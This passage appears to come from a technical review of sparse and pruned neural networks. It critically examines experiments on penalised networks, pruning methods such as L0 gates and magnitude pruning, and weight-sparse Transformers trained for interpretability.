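These networks have 43 non-zero weights per observation for the linear target and between 82 and 140 for the others. This ratio, S/n, is also the usual error term for fitting S weights to n observations. Always predicting the mean response gives an excess risk of only 19, so an error term this large gives no reason to expect the networks to predict well. Yet they did better than every alternative, so something other than the number of non-zero weights must have limited how much noise they fitted. It may have been the size of the weights or the path that training took, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

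Ohn and Kim conclude that the penalty removes redundant weights according to the complexity of the true function. The low share of weights kept for the linear target and the high shares for the functions with jumps support this, but the result for the sine of the sum does not. That function is a smooth function of a single linear combination, so in theory it needs few weights, but the networks kept more for it than for either of the more complicated compositions.

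The change with sample size doesn't follow the theory closely either. In theory, the best S for a general function of ten inputs with α = 2 grows by a factor of 2^(10/14), or 1.64, when n doubles. The largest increase in the table is 10%. For the linear target, S should stay the same, but it fell by a tenth. The standard deviations between repetitions are 3 to 11 percentage points, so the changes for the linear target, the sine and the second function with jumps are about three standard errors. The other three changes could be chance. But a single doubling of a small sample is a weak test of a rate, because the constants and logarithms that rates leave out matter most when n is small.

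### Four real data sets

Ohn and Kim also compared the methods on four public classification tasks. The Haberman task is to predict whether each of 306 patients survived for five years after breast cancer surgery. The others are to detect signs of diabetic retinopathy in 1,151 eye images, identify the winner in 957 final tic-tac-toe positions, and decide whether each of 106 DNA sequences is a promoter. For each task, they trained on 70% of the data, tested on the rest and repeated this for 50 random splits. The table gives the average accuracy for three of the tasks, with the spread between splits in brackets.

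| Data | Training and test cases | Dense network | Sparse network | Best method without a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 669 and 288 | 0.974 (0.011) | 0.980 (0.009) | 0.978 |
| Promoter | 74 and 32 | 0.859 (0.062) | 0.877 (0.047) | 0.873 |
| Retinopathy | 805 and 346 | 0.716 (0.029) | 0.699 (0.038) | 0.665 |

The sparse network came first on tic-tac-toe and promoter and second on retinopathy and Haberman. All the differences between the sparse and dense networks are small, amounting on an average split to two boards out of 288, about half a DNA sequence out of 32 and six eye images out of 346. Each difference is smaller than the spread between splits. Ohn and Kim call the figures in brackets standard errors, but they are about as large as the standard deviation expected for a single split. With 32 test sequences, for example, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about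 0.06. Averaging over 50 splits makes the means more stable, but every split reuses the same few hundred observations, so the ranking might not hold on new data.

Ohn and Kim suggest that the sparse network did less well on Haberman and retinopathy because these datasets have few inputs (3 and 19). To test this, they simulated classification problems with 100 observations and 5, 20, 35 or 50 inputs, only half of which affected the label. With 5 inputs, both kinds of network did worse than the other methods. As the number of inputs grew, the sparse network overtook the others. The simulation may explain the Haberman result, where a method without a network did best. It doesn't explain the retinopathy result, where the dense network did best, because having few inputs also hurt dense networks in the simulation.

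The tic-tac-toe data also violate the classification theorem's assumption that the probability of each label stays away from 0 and 1. A final board determines the winner, so the probability is always 0 or 1. The sparse network still had its highest accuracy on these data, which is possible because the theorem's conditions are sufficient for its guarantee but not necessary for high accuracy.

### Time series

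Kengne and Wade (2023) compared penalised and unpenalised networks on four simulated time series. In two of them, the next value depended on earlier values and on a second series. The other two took only the values 1 and −1. The training series had 250, 500 or 1,000 observations, the networks had two hidden layers of 100 nodes, and each experiment ran 100 times. The candidate settings were

λ = 10^(-i) log n/n and τ = 10^(-j)/log n, with i and j from 0 to 10.

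At n = 1,000, λ ranges from 7 × 10⁻¹³ to 0.0069, the BIC penalty for noise of variance 1, and τ ranges from 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.14. The penalised network had a lower error than the unpenalised one on the first series, a slightly lower error on the second, and generally a lower excess risk on the two binary series.

The comparison gives the penalised network an advantage. Kengne and Wade chose among 121 combinations of λ and τ using a second simulated series as long as the first, while the unpenalised network had no settings to choose. Many of the combinations impose effectively no penalty. With i = 10, the total penalty on a network with about 10,700 weights is below 10⁻⁸ even if every weight incurs the maximum. If each run starts from different random weights, choosing the best of many such runs on validation data lowers the error even when the penalty has no effect. A fairer test would train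 121 unpenalised networks and select among them in the same way. A real user would have only one series and would have to set aside part of it for validation.

Kurisu and colleagues simulated eight autoregressions with 400 observations and repeated each experiment 500 times. They do not report any advantage of the penalised network over the unpenalised one. Both networks did much better than kernel ridge regression when the true function was rough or had jumps, and slightly better when it had a simple low-dimensional structure. Kernel ridge regression did better than both networks in one of the eight models. These results support using networks for such series, but not adding a penalty.

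Kurisu and colleagues' choice of τ = 10⁻⁹ may explain why the two networks performed alike. The clipped L1 penalty has a slope only for weights within τ of zero, and they trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, which typically moves a weight by up to about 0.001 per step. A weight that crosses zero in steps of this size lands within 10⁻⁹ of zero only about once in 500,000 crossings. So if Adam simply followed the gradient of the penalised objective, the penalty had almost no effect on training. The same applies to most values of τ in Kengne and Wade's grid, but not to the largest. At τ = 0.14 the penalty acts like an ordinary L1 penalty on all smaller weights, so any real benefit in Kengne and Wade's experiments probably came from settings that the theorems do not allow.

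### Penalties and pruning in large networks

Louizos and colleagues proposed random gates under an L0 penalty both to speed up networks and to reduce overfitting. The method compressed networks well on small data sets. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, tested it on two larger tasks, translation from English to German with a Transformer and the classification of ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. They gave each weight its own gate and compared the result with three other methods:

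- Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero at intervals during training, until a chosen share is zero. A deleted weight can return.
- Variational dropout adds random noise to each weight, learns how much noise the weight tolerates, and removes the noisiest weights after training.
- Random pruning deletes weights at random and serves as a lower limit for the others.

Gale and colleagues ran more than 4,000 experiments in which 50% to 98% of the weights were zero. All methods trained for the same number of steps but used different amounts of computation. On the Transformer, magnitude pruning trained 1.24 times as fast as the L0 gates and 1.65 times as fast as variational dropout.

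The L0 gates and variational dropout gave the best translations at low and moderate sparsity, and magnitude pruning gave the best at high sparsity. This is surprising because the gates can learn how many weights to keep in each layer, while magnitude pruning removed the same share from every layer. The gates kept more weights in the embeddings, for example, and fewer in some of the attention matrices, but this did not give them a significant advantage. With equal training time, magnitude pruning would do better still, because it could use the time it saves to train for more steps, and longer training is known to improve these translations.

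In hundreds of runs with the L0 penalty, ResNet-50 either kept its full accuracy with no weights removed or became sparse and classified about as well as random guessing. Gale and colleagues point to the difference between the random gates used in training and the fixed gates in the final network. A gate that is closed in, say, 10% of training draws is open in the final network. When they applied gates to individual weights of another image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the network was sparse during training, but its final version had no zero weights. The settings that did produce zeros reduced accuracy significantly.

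ResNet-50 trained with variational dropout reached over 70% accuracy with less than 4% of its weights, compared with 76.69% for the dense network. But variational dropout needed more than twice the memory of the standard network, and a training run took 9.75 hours on 32 processors. Magnitude pruning took 12.5 hours on 8 processors, about a third of the processor time.

Gale and colleagues then manually improved magnitude pruning by leaving the first layer dense, pruning only 80% of the last layer's weights and training for 1.5 times as many steps. With 80% of all weights at zero, accuracy was 76.52%, only 0.17 percentage points below the dense network. The dense network was trained for only the standard number of steps, so the gap may be larger at equal training. ResNet-50 can still reach nearly full accuracy without about four fifths of its weights, but this result provides no evidence that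 removing them improves predictions.

Gale and colleagues also tested whether the final pattern of zeros alone is enough to match a pruned network's accuracy. They kept the positions of the non-zero weights, gave those weights new random values and trained only them. They also tried the original initial values, which had worked in earlier experiments on small networks. In both tasks, the retrained networks were less accurate than the pruned ones, and the difference grew with sparsity. Doubling the number of training steps for the new random weights reduced the difference but did not remove it.

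In the theory, the sparsity constraint was supposed to be hard mainly because of the search over positions for the nonzero weights. In these experiments good positions were already known, but gradient descent still did not find weights as good as those found by pruning. Training a large network and shrinking it gradually seems to help optimisation in a way that a bound based on the final number of weights can't capture.

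The study covers only two architectures, and Gale and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might do much better at settings they didn't try. This caveat applies especially to the L0 gates, which had rarely been used in networks of this size.

### Accuracy does not always change steadily with sparsity

When He, Xie and colleagues (2022) pruned image classifiers in *Sparse Double Descent*, test accuracy first fell, then rose, then fell again as they removed more weights. The trade-off in the theorems, by contrast, has a single best S, so the error should first fall and then rise as S falls. Because light pruning can increase overfitting, someone who tries only a few sparsity levels may stop too early and conclude that sparsity is harmful.

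The pattern contradicts the belief that fewer weights always mean less overfitting, but it is consistent with the theorems. These give upper bounds on the error of networks that minimise a penalised or constrained objective. The actual error can rise and fall while staying below such a bound, and a pruned network need not minimise either objective.

Standard pruning methods also train the network again after each round of deletion, so a pruned network may beat the original simply because it has trained for longer. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) examined the effects of longer training and smaller size separately, and found that both were needed to explain the improvement. At some sparsity levels, pruned networks had a lower training loss than the dense network, which the researchers attributed to the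 longer training. At others, pruning acted as regularisation and reduced the harm from mislabelled examples, which they attributed to the smaller size.

A sparsity penalty is meant to reduce the number of weights, even though this makes the network fit the training data less well. Reports that pruning improves accuracy are therefore weak evidence for the theory of penalised networks unless the dense network had as much training as the pruned one.

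### Weight-sparse language models

Gao and colleagues used sparsity to make language models easier to understand, and accepted a loss of accuracy in return. They trained Transformers on Python code under a fixed limit on the number of non-zero weights, most of them with eight layers and a width of 2,048. In these experiments total size and the number of non-zero weights have different effects:

- At a fixed total size, fewer non-zero weights give a higher loss but simpler circuits. A circuit is the part of the model that is sufficient for one task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.
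- At a fixed number of non-zero weights, a larger total size gives both a lower loss and simpler circuits.

Gao and colleagues note that the second result fits the counting argument. In that argument, the error from fitting noise depends on the total number of weights only through a logarithm, so a much wider network adds little to this error and can approximate the target better.

The first result shows the other side of the trade-off. The data contain up to 35 billion tokens (words or fragments of code), and the models have at most tens of millions of non-zero weights, so S/n is around 0.001. This ratio is only a rough guide, because neighbouring tokens depend on one another and the loss is not a squared error, but it suggests that overfitting is a minor problem here and that removing weights mainly makes the approximation worse. In Ohn and Kim's simulations S/n was at least 43, so there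 was far more noise to avoid fitting.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because the fastest circuits on a modern graphics processor multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't process scattered non-zero weights efficiently. On the H100 processor, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the others. The training method also computes gradients for every weight, including those at zero, and leaves many nodes permanently inactive. Keeping only a thousandth of the weights therefore doesn't reduce computation a thousandfold, and on current hardware it may not reduce it at all.

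The count of non-zero weights also leaves out a dense part of the model. Gao and colleagues added a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, so that the sparse weights would not have to encode which token tends to follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. A Transformer of the usual proportions with eight layers and a width of 2,048 has about 400 million weights, so keeping 1 in 1,000 would leave about 400,000, a tenth of the size of the table. The table is easy to interpret, which was the aim, but the loss of such a model would depend on about 4.6 million numbers rather than 400,000.

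Sparse models need more computation, but they are simpler inside. When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on the training distribution, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average over 20 simple tasks. The two models were not matched for computation. More training data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so lowering the loss conflicts with keeping circuits small in training as well as in the choice of S. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work to single weights and reports that people can individually interpret a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones.

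Gao and colleagues also compared their limit with an L0 penalty, using the random gates of Louizos and colleagues on a small language task. When the penalty was strong, the original method tended to switch off every weight, and the model could then learn nothing more. They therefore started with some gates open and others closed, and removed the penalty once the number of open gates reached a set minimum. Even with these changes, the penalised models had a slightly higher loss than those trained with the limit at every level of sparsity, though the comparison did not match the models on computation.

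The objective itself, rather than the gates, may be partly responsible for the tendency to switch off every weight. In the example of the line 6x − 3, a λ just above 1 removes all three weights at once, even with exact minimisation. A limit on the number of weights can't cause this collapse, because using fewer weights than the limit allows doesn't lower the objective. For large networks, the available experiments favour constraints and gradual pruning over the fixed L0 penalty, although the theory of adaptive rates favours the penalty.
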